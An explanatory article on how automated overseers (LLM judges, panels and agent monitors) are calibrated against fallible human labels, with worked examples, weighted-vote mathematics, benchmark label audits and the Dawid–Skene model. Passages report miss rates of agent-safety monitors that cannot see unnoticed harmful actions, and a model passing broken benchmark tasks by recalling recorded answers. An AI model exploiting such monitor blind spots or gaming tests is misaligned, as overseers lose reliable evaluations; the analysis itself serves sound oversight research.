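# Circularity in calibrating automated overseers against the labels they are meant to check

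## What are automated overseers calibrated against?

An automated overseer is an AI system that people use to grade, monitor or check the outputs or labels of other systems. Most current overseers are large language models following a written instruction, such as to decide whether an answer is factually correct. People use them because AI systems now produce far more text, code and actions than anyone can read. A single automated evaluator that gives a verdict on an item is called a judge, and several judges whose verdicts are combined into one are called a panel. Before relying on a judge, users normally test it by comparing its verdicts with existing answers, most of them from human annotators. Those answers also contain mistakes, and finding such mistakes is often the reason for using an overseer.

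### Three settings

The most familiar job of an automated overseer is grading model outputs. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on detecting factual errors in language models' answers, used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to label answers as correct or incorrect because there were too many for its authors to annotate by hand. To check this judge, the authors ran it on 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA, a question set that comes with human labels, and its verdict matched the human one on 95.3% of them. They recognized that a detector trained on the judge's labels could learn the judge's quirks instead of factual error, and they relied on the match with human labels to guard against this.

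Automated overseers have more recently begun to monitor agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on its user's computer, and since August 2026 an automated check has by default replaced the user's own approval of each command on most non-enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which the experimenters swapped one ordinary permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The experimenters knew the right verdict in advance because they had planted the commands, but the right verdict on a real incident is less certain. For an earlier version of the check, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases, collected from sessions in which an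 employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. That set could not include a harmful action that nobody noticed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but this comparison also excludes anything nobody noticed.

An overseer can also look for wrong labels in a dataset. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by experts. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. It released the corrected version in June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the earlier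 set. If anyone had scored the reviewing AI by its agreement with the recorded answers, every valid objection to one of those answers would have lowered its score.

### The usual procedure

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard arrangement in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. A large set of items has verdicts from the judge only, and a much smaller calibration set has both verdicts and human labels. Their model treats the human label as the truth. The developer measures each judge's agreement with the labels on the calibration set, then keeps the judge that agrees most or adjusts its instructions until agreement improves. With a panel, the developer gives more weight to the judges that agree more with the labels.

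*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, compared two candidate judges, a DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 5, against one author's labels. Without seeing either judge's verdicts, the author labelled all 252 responses on which the judges had disagreed and another 252 on which they had agreed. Weighted for how common each group was, agreement with the author was 91.4% for DeepSeek and 90.0% for Claude. DeepSeek tended to reject answers the author accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers the author rejected. The study used DeepSeek for its reported scores, partly because of its higher agreement and partly because it was less inclined to credit borderline answers. A 1.4-point difference in agreement with one person therefore helped determine the level of every score in the study. Rescoring everything with Claude raised the absolute scores by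 four to fifteen points, although the comparisons that mattered to the paper kept their direction and significance.

When an automated judge and a human label differ, the judge is usually assumed to be wrong, but the error may be in the label. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model relabelled texts that people had already labelled as hate speech or not. It matched 6,772 of the human labels (86.4%) and differed from 1,066. In 748 of those mismatches, the model labelled as hate a text that people had labelled as harmless. The paper attributes the mismatches to noise from the model, and perhaps most of them are. But some of the 748 may be hate speech that the annotators missed, and the agreement rate does not show how many. Expert labels leave the same doubt. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1,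 grading medical answers, matched doctors' assessments about as often as doctors matched one another. That is a respectable result for the judge, but when two doctors give opposite verdicts on the same question, at least one is wrong, unless the question has no settled answer.

Panels of judges need more from the labels than single judges do. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) explains that each added judge multiplies the possible patterns of verdicts, and human labels are needed to learn what each pattern means. The label budget therefore limits both the size of the panel and the choice of rule for combining verdicts. Developers commonly keep the judges with the highest measured accuracy and drop the others. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues against this when the goal is a trustworthy probability and not just a winner. On the benchmark RewardBench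 2, a panel of all 174 judges had less than half the prediction loss of the best five. Both panels learn from the same calibration labels, however, so both approaches rely on agreement with those labels and differ in how they use it.

Panels that clean datasets can depend on the labels in a less visible way. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) used three language models to vote on the correct label for each item. It kept the items where the vote matched the original label and gave a human annotator a sample of 500 from the rest. If the panel and the original label were wrong in the same way, the item was kept without human review.

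### Ten items, two judges

In an invented example, a language model answers ten arithmetic questions, annotators label each answer right or wrong, and two judges grade the same answers.

| Item | Form of answer | Truth | Existing label | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | decimal | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | decimal | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 3 | decimal | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
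| 4 | decimal | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | decimal | right | right | wrong | right |
| 6 | decimal | right | right | right | right |
| 7 | decimal | right | right | right | right |
| 8 | decimal | right | right | right | right |
| 9 | fraction | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| 10 | fraction | right | wrong | wrong | right |

The truth is the correct verdict on an item, which may never be observed outside invented examples. The existing label is the verdict that people or models recorded, and it may be wrong. Here it is wrong on items 9 and 10, because the annotators worked from a key in decimals and rejected correct fractions. Agreement is the share of items on which a judge matches the existing label (9 out of 10 for A, 7 out of 10 for B). Accuracy is the share on which a judge matches the truth (7 out of 10 for A, 9 out of 10 for B).

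A confusion matrix breaks accuracy down by counting how often a judge gives each verdict on right answers and on wrong ones. Judge A marks all four of the truly wrong answers as wrong, but also three of the six right ones. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that a judge calls positive, where "positive" means the thing being looked for, here a wrong answer. It is 100% for A and 75% for B. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that a judge calls negative, and it is 50% for A and 100% for B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, which is 75% for A and 87.5% for B. Published figures nearly always use existing labels in place of the truth. In the TruthfulQA check above, the judge called 869 of 873 human-labelled incorrect answers incorrect, and 897 of 980 human-labelled correct answers correct. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* reports these as a sensitivity of 99.5%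 and a specificity of 91.5%, and the overall agreement as "accuracy". The matrix does not show whether the 83 answers that humans labelled correct and the judge called incorrect are false alarms by the judge or errors that the labellers missed.

Judge B's mistake on item 2 and judge A's on item 5 are random errors. The mistakes in the labels for the two fractions are systematic. They recur on a recognisable kind of item, so a longer list of questions would contain more of them. Judge A makes the same systematic error as the annotators.

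Conditional independence means that once the truth about an item is known, one judge's verdict gives no further information about another's. Judges A and B meet this condition because B is always correct on the truly right answers, whatever A does, and A is always correct on the truly wrong ones, so its verdict does not help predict B's errors there. Judge A and the existing labels are not conditionally independent, since among the six truly right answers, A rejects both that the annotators rejected and only one of the other four.

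### How to weight a vote

For a panel there is a known best way to count votes, under strict conditions. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace it to work by Nitzan and Paroush in 1982. A judge of accuracy p receives the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds that the judge is correct. Write each verdict as +1 or −1, multiply it by the judge's weight, add up the products, and take the sign of the total as the panel's verdict.

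The reasoning is short. Suppose that a judge is correct with probability p on positive and on negative items alike. A positive verdict is then p/(1 − p) times as probable if the item is truly positive as it is if the item is truly negative, and a negative verdict tells the same amount in the other direction. If the judges are conditionally independent, these ratios multiply across the panel, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. When positive and negative items are equally common, the sign of the sum therefore picks out the more probable truth for each pattern of verdicts, and no rule that sees only the verdicts can make fewer errors on average. (If one class is more common, a constant added to the sum corrects for it. If a judge's error rates differ between the classes, its positive and negative verdicts need separate weights, built from sensitivity and specificity.)

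A judge with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20 and a judge with p = 0.7 gets 0.85, so the better judge outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three. When the judges are equally accurate, the rule reduces to a majority vote, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows for panels of language models. The weight is zero at p = 0.5 and negative below that, so the panel counts the vote of a judge with p < 0.5 in reverse. This is why, as Li points out, a judge with p = 0.3 is as useful as one with p = 0.7.

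All this requires p, which is unknown. Berend and Kontorovich consider estimating it by asking the judge m questions and dividing the number of correct replies, k, by m. With enough questions, the estimated weights do practically as well as the true ones. But this requires knowing which replies are correct. In practice, k is the number of replies that match the existing labels, so k/m measures agreement with those labels rather than accuracy. A larger calibration set makes the estimate of agreement more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the judge's accuracy.

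In the table, the substitution swaps the two judges' weights. Weights based on accuracy would be 0.85 for A and 2.20 for B, while weights based on agreement are 2.20 for A and 0.85 for B. A single weight is only a rough summary of each judge, because neither has equal error rates on both classes. On the two fractions, where the judges disagree, a panel using the accuracy weights would correct the labels, while a panel using the agreement weights repeats the labels' mistake.

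The calibration is circular because people use an overseer to catch errors in labels, or in systems that learned from those labels, and they select, tune and weight the overseer by how well it matches the same labels. An overseer that repeats the labels' systematic errors therefore scores better than one that catches them. The size of the difference depends on how often the labels are wrong and how often the overseer shares the mistake. Some statistical methods try to estimate p from the overseers' verdicts alone, but they rely on assumptions of their own.

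### Who validates the validators?

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) approached the problem from the perspective of software developers. They observed that a language model that grades outputs has the same faults as the model it grades, yet many tools asked users simply to trust it. Their tool, EvalGen, has the user validate the checks and calibrates them by agreement, with that one user's grades as the existing labels. A language model proposes criteria for a good output and writes several candidate checks for each, either as program code or as instructions to a judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen then keeps the candidate that best fits those marks, failing many of the outputs the user disliked and few of those the user liked.

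The researchers then watched nine practitioners use the tool on a task of extracting names from tweets, and found that the grades were unstable. Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some participants wanted new criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they had not foreseen. Others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of these participants began by rejecting any output that contained an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs decided that it was enough if most entities were proper nouns. Participants went back and changed earlier grades, though one twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with previous grades, without believing that it was bad.

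The study was small, with nine people each using the tool for at most forty minutes, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer practice would settle the criteria. Participants were adapting their criteria to the behaviour of a particular model, and a new model or prompt would start the process again. The researchers also question whether there is a fixed "ground truth" to elicit. There plainly is for arithmetic, where a correct fraction is correct whatever the annotator's key contains. For a summary or a product description, the truth may be only the verdict a careful grader would eventually reach, so a label from the first ten minutes of grading can be wrong by that grader's own later standard. A judge tuned on the early labels then reproduces a standard the grader has already abandoned.

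## How does calibration reward wrong labels?

For yes/no verdicts, simple bookkeeping gives the exact difference between a judge's agreement with the existing labels and its accuracy. On any item the judge is right or wrong, and so is the label. If both are right, they match. If both are wrong, they also match, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. If only one of them is right, they differ. Writing P for the share of items in each group,

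agreement = P(both right) + P(both wrong)

accuracy = P(both right) + P(judge right, label wrong)

and therefore

agreement = accuracy + P(both wrong) − P(judge right, label wrong).

Agreement goes up with every labelling mistake the judge repeats and down with every one it catches. A perfect judge catches them all, so its agreement equals the share of labels that are right. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%, and a judge that scores more than 90% must be repeating some of the mistakes. (Where an item has more than two possible answers, a judge and a label can be wrong in different ways, and only identical wrong answers add to agreement.)

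### Random label errors

Suppose that every label is right with the same probability q, regardless of the item and of the judge's verdict on it. A judge with accuracy p then matches the label with probability

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p.

If q is above one half, 2q − 1 is positive, so agreement rises linearly with accuracy. Given enough items, the most accurate judge also has the highest agreement, but the gaps in agreement are smaller than the gaps in accuracy. With q = 0.9, judges with accuracies of 95% and 85% have agreements of 86% and 78%. Anyone who knows q can solve the equation for p. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar inversion to recover a model's accuracy from an imperfect judge's verdicts.

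The assumption requires q to be the same for positive and negative items, but annotators who look for harmful outputs may well overlook harm more often than they invent it. Suppose annotators review 500 harmful and 500 harmless outputs, and they label all the harmless ones correctly but miss a random 40% of the harmful ones. A strict judge catches 95% of the harmful outputs and clears 85% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy is 90%. A lenient judge catches 75% and clears 95%, for an accuracy of 85%. Yet the strict judge agrees with the annotators' labels 72% of the time, and the lenient judge 75%. The ranking reverses even though neither judge is more likely to miss the harmful outputs that the annotators missed than the ones they caught.

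### A judge that shares the errors

Systematic errors can do more damage. In the following invented example, 100 of 1,000 items carry a systematic label error. Judge A is right on 95% of the items everywhere. Judge B is slightly better than A on the 900 correctly labelled items but repeats 90 of the 100 label errors. (These are new judges. In the ten-item table above, it was A that shared the annotators' mistake.)

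| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 900 correctly labelled items | 855 | 873 |
| Right on the 100 mislabelled items | 95 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Agreement with the labels | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Weight from accuracy | 2.94 | 2.02 |
| Weight from agreement | 1.82 | 3.26 |

A matches 855 correct labels and 5 wrong ones, for a total of 860. B matches 873 correct labels and 90 wrong ones, for a total of 963. A perfect judge would agree with 90% of the labels and receive a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so B has both higher agreement and a higher weight than a perfect judge would.

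In the table, B is right on 18 more of the correctly labelled items, and A is right on 85 more of the mislabelled ones, so A leads in accuracy by 85 − 18 = 67 items. But a judge who is right about a mislabelled item disagrees with its label, so B leads in agreement by 85 + 18 = 103. In general, agreement puts two judges in the wrong order exactly when their numbers of correct judgements differ more on the mislabelled items than on the correctly labelled ones.

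A lead in agreement is therefore safe if it exceeds twice the share of wrong labels, because the most the judges can differ on mislabelled items is on all of them. With 10% wrong labels, the lead must exceed 20 points. The finance study in the previous section chose between two judges partly on a difference of 1.4 points, which would be safe on this test only if fewer than 0.7% of the labels were wrong. This is a worst-case bound, and smaller leads will often be correct, but the agreement figures alone are not enough to tell which.

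### Feeding the verdicts back

Suppose a developer combines A and B into a panel, weights each by its agreement with the current labels, and uses the panel's verdicts as the next round's labels. With only two judges, the one with more weight decides every disagreement, so the new labels are B's verdicts. This corrects 10 of the 100 original errors but adds 27 new ones, so the number of wrong labels rises from 100 to 117.

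In the second round, B matches every label, so the formula gives it an infinite weight. A has not changed, but its agreement falls to about 84.5% if its mistakes are independent of B's. Later rounds change nothing, because the labels and B's verdicts are identical. Someone who watched only the agreement figures would see B improve from 96.3% to 100% and miss the fall in label accuracy from 90% to 88.3%. Weights based on true accuracy would have let A decide and left 50 wrong labels.

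A larger panel can avoid this problem. If a third judge is as accurate as A and errs independently of the other two, the two accurate judges have a combined weight of 3.63, just enough to outvote B, and the panel's verdicts contain only about 14 errors. So relabelling can improve a dataset when the judges that don't share its errors outweigh those that do. If the third judge instead repeats B's 90 errors, all 90 remain. They also remain if the developer keeps only the judge with the highest agreement, which is common practice.

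Some errors get past every available judge. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models tried to tell valid labels from invalid ones. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, and only 2% were caught by all 14. A weighted vote of these models would accept that 26% whatever positive weights it used. If the results of the vote became the new labels, those errors would remain, with every model supporting them.

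### Errors in answer keys

A 10% error rate is modest compared with those found in recent audits. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examined two benchmarks for systems that translate plain-language questions into database queries. SQL experts confirmed errors in 52.8% of 498 examples from BIRD and 62.8% of 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow, counting ambiguous questions as errors. An AI reviewer had written a report on each example, and people who judge with AI help may lean towards the AI's view. But Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, audited 200 random BIRD queries by hand and found errors in 34%. Published error rates for BIRD range from about 7% to over 50%, partly because auditors define errors differently.

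Many of these errors are systematic. One BIRD item has a note that equates grades 1 through 12 with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. A judge that adopts this reading will agree with the key wherever the same note applies. Expert review does not reliably remove such errors. Doctoral students and industry engineers reviewed the version that BIRD's maintainers released in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors in Zhou and colleagues' sample remained. Zhou and colleagues also suspect, based on how system rankings correlate, that BIRD's hidden test set contains similar errors. If so, testing a judge on fresh labels from the same process would not reveal that it had learned the process's mistakes.

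In programming benchmarks, the answer key is a set of tests that a correct program should pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that models tend to fail, but the flawed problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Three experts had vetted each problem before OpenAI included it.

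OpenAI then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, while engineers who formed their own judgment before seeing the automated analysis counted 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Some tests reject correct programs because they require details missing from the task description, and others accept incomplete programs. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, more than the share that OpenAI considers sound, so they must be passing some of the broken ones.

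A model can pass a broken task by remembering the recorded solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release history. A model without that memory could write a working fix and still fail. Likewise, a judge that had seen a benchmark's answers in training could match the wrong ones as well as the right ones, which would raise its agreement with the labels.

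Errors also cluster by subject. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. It accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some of the revisions changed only the accompanying explanation, which does not affect scoring. Among the questions that failed the first check, 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers were wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers could not determine whether most answers were right or wrong. The review used models' answers as one source of evidence, so it may have missed errors that the models share with the answer key.

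Image recognition lets us examine the two terms of the identity more closely, because people have relabelled all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set twice. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to one relabelling and 15.7% according to the other. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) keeps 30,908 records from the first relabelling and reports that 8.09% of their original labels are wrong. So even a careful audit gives only an approximate error rate.

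Guo then looked at the images that 66 image classifiers had all "failed". Of these, 61% had a wrong label, and for 71%, at least one classifier had named an object that the relabellers found in the picture. So when many classifiers disagree with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the classifiers are, but each classifier still loses a point. This also matters for anyone who calibrates judges on difficult cases, because a set of items that models get wrong tends to contain more label errors than the data it came from.

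ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark built from such failures, and Guo found no correct answer in the key for about a third of its ImageNet pictures. Guo rescored the best classifier against what the relabellers saw, using only the pictures that contain a recognised object. Its accuracy barely changed, from 64.3% to 65.3%. However, 26% of its original errors became correct because it had named something in the picture, and 13% of its original successes became errors because it had matched a label for something that wasn't there. The first change raised its accuracy by about nine percentage points, and the second lowered it by about eight. The classifier had repeated label errors almost as often as it had been marked wrong for correct answers, and the overall score didn't reveal either problem.

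Current AI judges find only some of these errors. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check labels and counted a label as wrong when both marked it wrong. On random ImageNet images, they found 47% of the wrong labels. On another benchmark, ImageNet-A, they found one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator identified, although this annotator worked alone and left many images undecided.

### Disagreement behind a single label

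Labels for summaries, explanations or toxic comments often mislead even when nobody has made a mistake. Researchers combine several people's ratings of each item into one label, such as the median, which doesn't show whether the raters agreed. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined the individual ratings in three software-engineering benchmarks. In one, six people used a scale from 0 to 4 to rate notes explaining code changes. Their ratings differed by two points or more on nearly half of the notes.

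Pooling can also make a judge look better than people. GPT-4 seemed to outperform human raters on the notes they disagreed about most, but it was scored against a pooled label, while each human was scored against other individuals' noisy ratings. When He and colleagues compared each human with the median of the others, GPT-4's advantage shrank. On disputed code summaries, they put a human rater in the judge's place, and that rater showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo. Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the human baseline.

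How well an automated judge agrees with human ratings also depends on who the raters are. SummEval is a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers rated separately. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) scored the summaries with one language model and compared its scores with both groups' ratings. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A developer would probably keep this judge if they checked it against the expert ratings but discard it if they used the crowd ratings.

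One crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random, and by the usual test of consistency their labels were good. But their ratings depended on which article was being summarised and hardly at all on which system had written the summary. The experts could predict the crowd's ratings no better than the judge could, and a judge 64 times larger than the smallest one tested did no better. Consistency between raters therefore can't rule out a systematic error that they all make. Narayanan does not establish that the experts were right, and the experts saw one another's scores before a second round, while the crowdworkers rated only once.

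Even the same raters can produce different labels if the question changes. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied items for which a rater considers more than one answer reasonable. Most rating tasks force a choice, such as whether or not a comment is toxic. A person who finds both answers defensible may pick "no", while a judge that also finds both defensible picks "yes". This counts as a disagreement, although both would have given the same reply if they could have ticked both answers. Guerdan and colleagues call all the answers a rater considers reasonable a response set, and argue that judges should match people's response sets. The user of the judge can then decide how to handle borderline cases. For example, a content filter might block anything that could reasonably be read as toxic.

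Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked each model for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. The human data contained only forced choices, so they modeled the human response sets. Their model has one main parameter, β, the probability that a person who chose the negative answer would also have ticked the positive one. If β is 0.3, 30 of every 100 people who answered "not toxic" would have accepted "toxic" as well. They varied β over the range they had measured in the judges, selected the best judge by each of several agreement measures, and checked how well that judge filtered content and estimated how common a property is.

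On toxicity, Mistral Small's filtering decisions best matched the human response sets, but it ranked seventh of eight judges when scored against forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first against forced choices, yet its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's. By contrast, on SNLI, where raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, the judge picked by a standard agreement measure was also the best at estimating how common the rated property is.

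The toxicity result shows that the way people are asked can overturn a ranking, but the human response sets are modelled, so how often this happens with real raters is still unknown. Guerdan and colleagues prove that collecting more forced choices would not identify the response sets. Under their model, infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced choices, unless the task tells raters how to resolve a borderline case. Adding a "maybe" option for items where both answers are reasonable is enough to fix this. Where the ratings already exist, about 100 further ratings in both formats let them select judges almost as well as they could with full knowledge of the response sets.

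### When is label noise harmless?

Despite these error rates, correcting a benchmark often changes model rankings little. Digital Applied (2026) reports that after Epoch AI corrected its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, models' scores rose but their order stayed similar. GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier rose from roughly 35% to about 72.5%. On Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues' corrections raised seven models' scores by 8 to 12 points and changed their order only by breaking one tie. On the relabelled half of ImageNet-Hard, Guo found that no top-ten model moved more than two places.

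The condition derived for judges A and B explains this stability. Errors in the answer key lower every model's score, but they change the order only if some models match the wrong answers much more often than others, or if the models' scores were already close. Models that fail the flawed items at similar rates keep their ranks, however many flawed items there are. The reply therefore works well for comparing models whose scores are far apart, but poorly for interpreting their absolute scores.

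The BIRD corrections turned out differently. Jin and Zhu fixed the errors in 100 sampled questions and retested 16 systems, and some moved up to nine places. One, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The systems' ranks on the uncorrected sample correlated at 0.85 with their ranks on the full benchmark, but at only 0.32 with their ranks on the corrected sample. Closely matched systems change places easily on 100 questions, but a 19-point gain is too large to dismiss for that reason.

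The choice of raters also matters more when models score close together. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), replacing crowd labels with expert labels did not change the ranking of six models. But win rates moved by up to about three points, and any two models less than about 4.3 points apart would have had at least a 5% chance of trading places. Resampling the items changed at least one model's position in 28% of cases.

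When annotators label an item differently because they genuinely disagree, a judge that follows their labels may not be repeating an error. If "toxic" has two defensible readings, a judge that adopts its annotators' reading has learned a convention, which is what a user who chose those annotators for their standards would want. This defence holds only if the annotators represent the people whose standard matters and the labels show which items are open to disagreement. A pooled label shows neither whom the annotators represent nor which items are open. The defence also doesn't cover labels that are wrong, such as an incorrect answer in a mathematics key or a test result that rejects a working program.

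The reply is weakest when the overseer's task is to find wrong labels. In the example of 1,000 items, judge A disputes 140 labels, 95 of them correctly, and judge B disputes 37, 10 of them correctly. A reviewer who followed up every objection would find most of the errors with A and almost none with B. Roughly two thirds of A's objections are correct, compared with about a quarter of B's. Scoring by agreement counts every objection as a mistake by the judge, so A loses more than three times as many points as B.

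## Can reliability be estimated when nobody knows the right answers?

Medical statisticians met this problem long before anyone used language models as judges. They often had to estimate a new diagnostic test's error rates by comparing it with an older test that was sometimes wrong too. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) explain that treating the older test as error-free gives the wrong error rates for the new one. In one of their examples, a computer program for diagnosis looked worse than it was because its evaluators took a physician's diagnosis as correct. Walter and Irwig describe the same temptation to assume that a senior clinician is always right.

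The alternative is to treat no source as correct and estimate the reliability of all of them together. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) did this for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Its model is still the starting point for most work on combining verdicts without trusted labels. An observer in this model is any source of verdicts, whether a person, an AI judge, or the process that produced the existing labels.

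### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene assume that each item has a true class, which nobody observes. They assume that each observer has a fixed confusion matrix, so the chance of a mistake depends on the item's true class and on nothing else about the item. They also assume that the observers' labels are independent of each other given the true class.

Suppose the observers decide whether answers are wrong, so that a "positive" item is a wrong answer. Let π be the share of answers that are truly wrong, and let observer j have sensitivity αⱼ and specificity βⱼ. If observers 1 and 2 call an answer wrong and observer 3 calls it right, the probability of these three verdicts is

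a = α₁ α₂ (1 − α₃) if the answer is truly wrong, and

b = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) β₃ if it is truly right.

Since nobody knows which case applies, the probability of the verdicts is πa + (1 − π)b. Multiplying over all items i gives the likelihood of the whole dataset:

L = ∏ᵢ [π aᵢ + (1 − π) bᵢ].

The maximum-likelihood estimates are the values of π, α and β that make L as large as possible. (With more than two classes, the bracket contains one term for each class.)

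Calculating each observer's error rates by counting requires the true classes, but inferring the probable true classes with Bayes' rule requires the error rates. Nobody knows either, and Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, call this a "circular problem". The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess about the true classes and then alternates between the two calculations. The maximisation step re-estimates the error rates from the current guess about the classes, and the expectation step recalculates the probability of each class from those error rates.

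### One round of the algorithm

Suppose ten answers each have an existing label and verdicts from two new judges, C and D. The starting guess for the probability that an answer is wrong is the fraction of these three ratings (the label and the two verdicts) that are "wrong". *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) starts the algorithm in the same way.

| Items | Existing label | Judge C | Judge D | Probability wrong, at the start | After one round |
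|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | right | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 1 | right | right | wrong | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 3 | right | right | right | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The starting probabilities add up to 5.33 wrong answers out of ten, so the first estimate of π is 0.53. The existing label is "wrong" for the three unanimous items, which each count as one wrong answer, and for one item that counts as two thirds of a wrong answer. The label's estimated sensitivity is therefore 3.67/5.33 = 0.69. The same weighted counting gives the other estimates.

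| Observer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Existing label | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Judge C | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Judge D | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The expectation step puts these numbers back into the formulas for a and b. For the two answers that only the label marks as right, a = 0.31 × 0.94 × 0.88 ≈ 0.26 and b = 0.93 × 0.21 × 0.29 ≈ 0.06. Multiplying a by π and b by 1 − π gives odds of about 5 to 1 that such an answer is wrong, a probability of 0.84. The other rows are calculated the same way, and the next round starts from the last column of the first table.

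Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. In this example, further rounds lead to a solution in which judge C never makes a mistake. Ten items are far too few to justify that conclusion, but the method makes no adjustment for small samples.

Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure". Raykar and colleagues add that it is guaranteed to reach only a local maximum, a solution that no small change improves but that may be worse than a more distant one. The usual remedy is to run it from many starting points (Hovy and colleagues use 100) and keep the most likely result. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) calculates a starting point from the statistical moments of the verdicts, and proves that one round of the algorithm from there reaches the best possible rate of error if the model is correct.

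EM makes no progress if a developer starts by treating the existing labels as certain truth. The first maximisation step then measures each judge's agreement with the labels, exactly as ordinary calibration does, and assigns the label source a sensitivity and specificity of 100%. The expectation step returns the same labels, so the algorithm stops where it began. The circular procedure is thus a fixed point of EM, but not the most likely solution here, because the ten items' verdicts are about four times as probable if judge C is always right as they are if the label is always right. In this example, starting with slightly less than full certainty in the labels would be enough to escape the fixed point.

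### The label as a fallible observer

The Dawid–Skene model treats the existing label like any other observer. It estimates the label's sensitivity and specificity, as it does for each judge, and in the example the label's sensitivity came out lower than either judge's. The model gives the label a finite weight in a vote, whereas ordinary calibration assumes the label's accuracy is 1, which makes its weight infinite, so no number of judges can overrule it.

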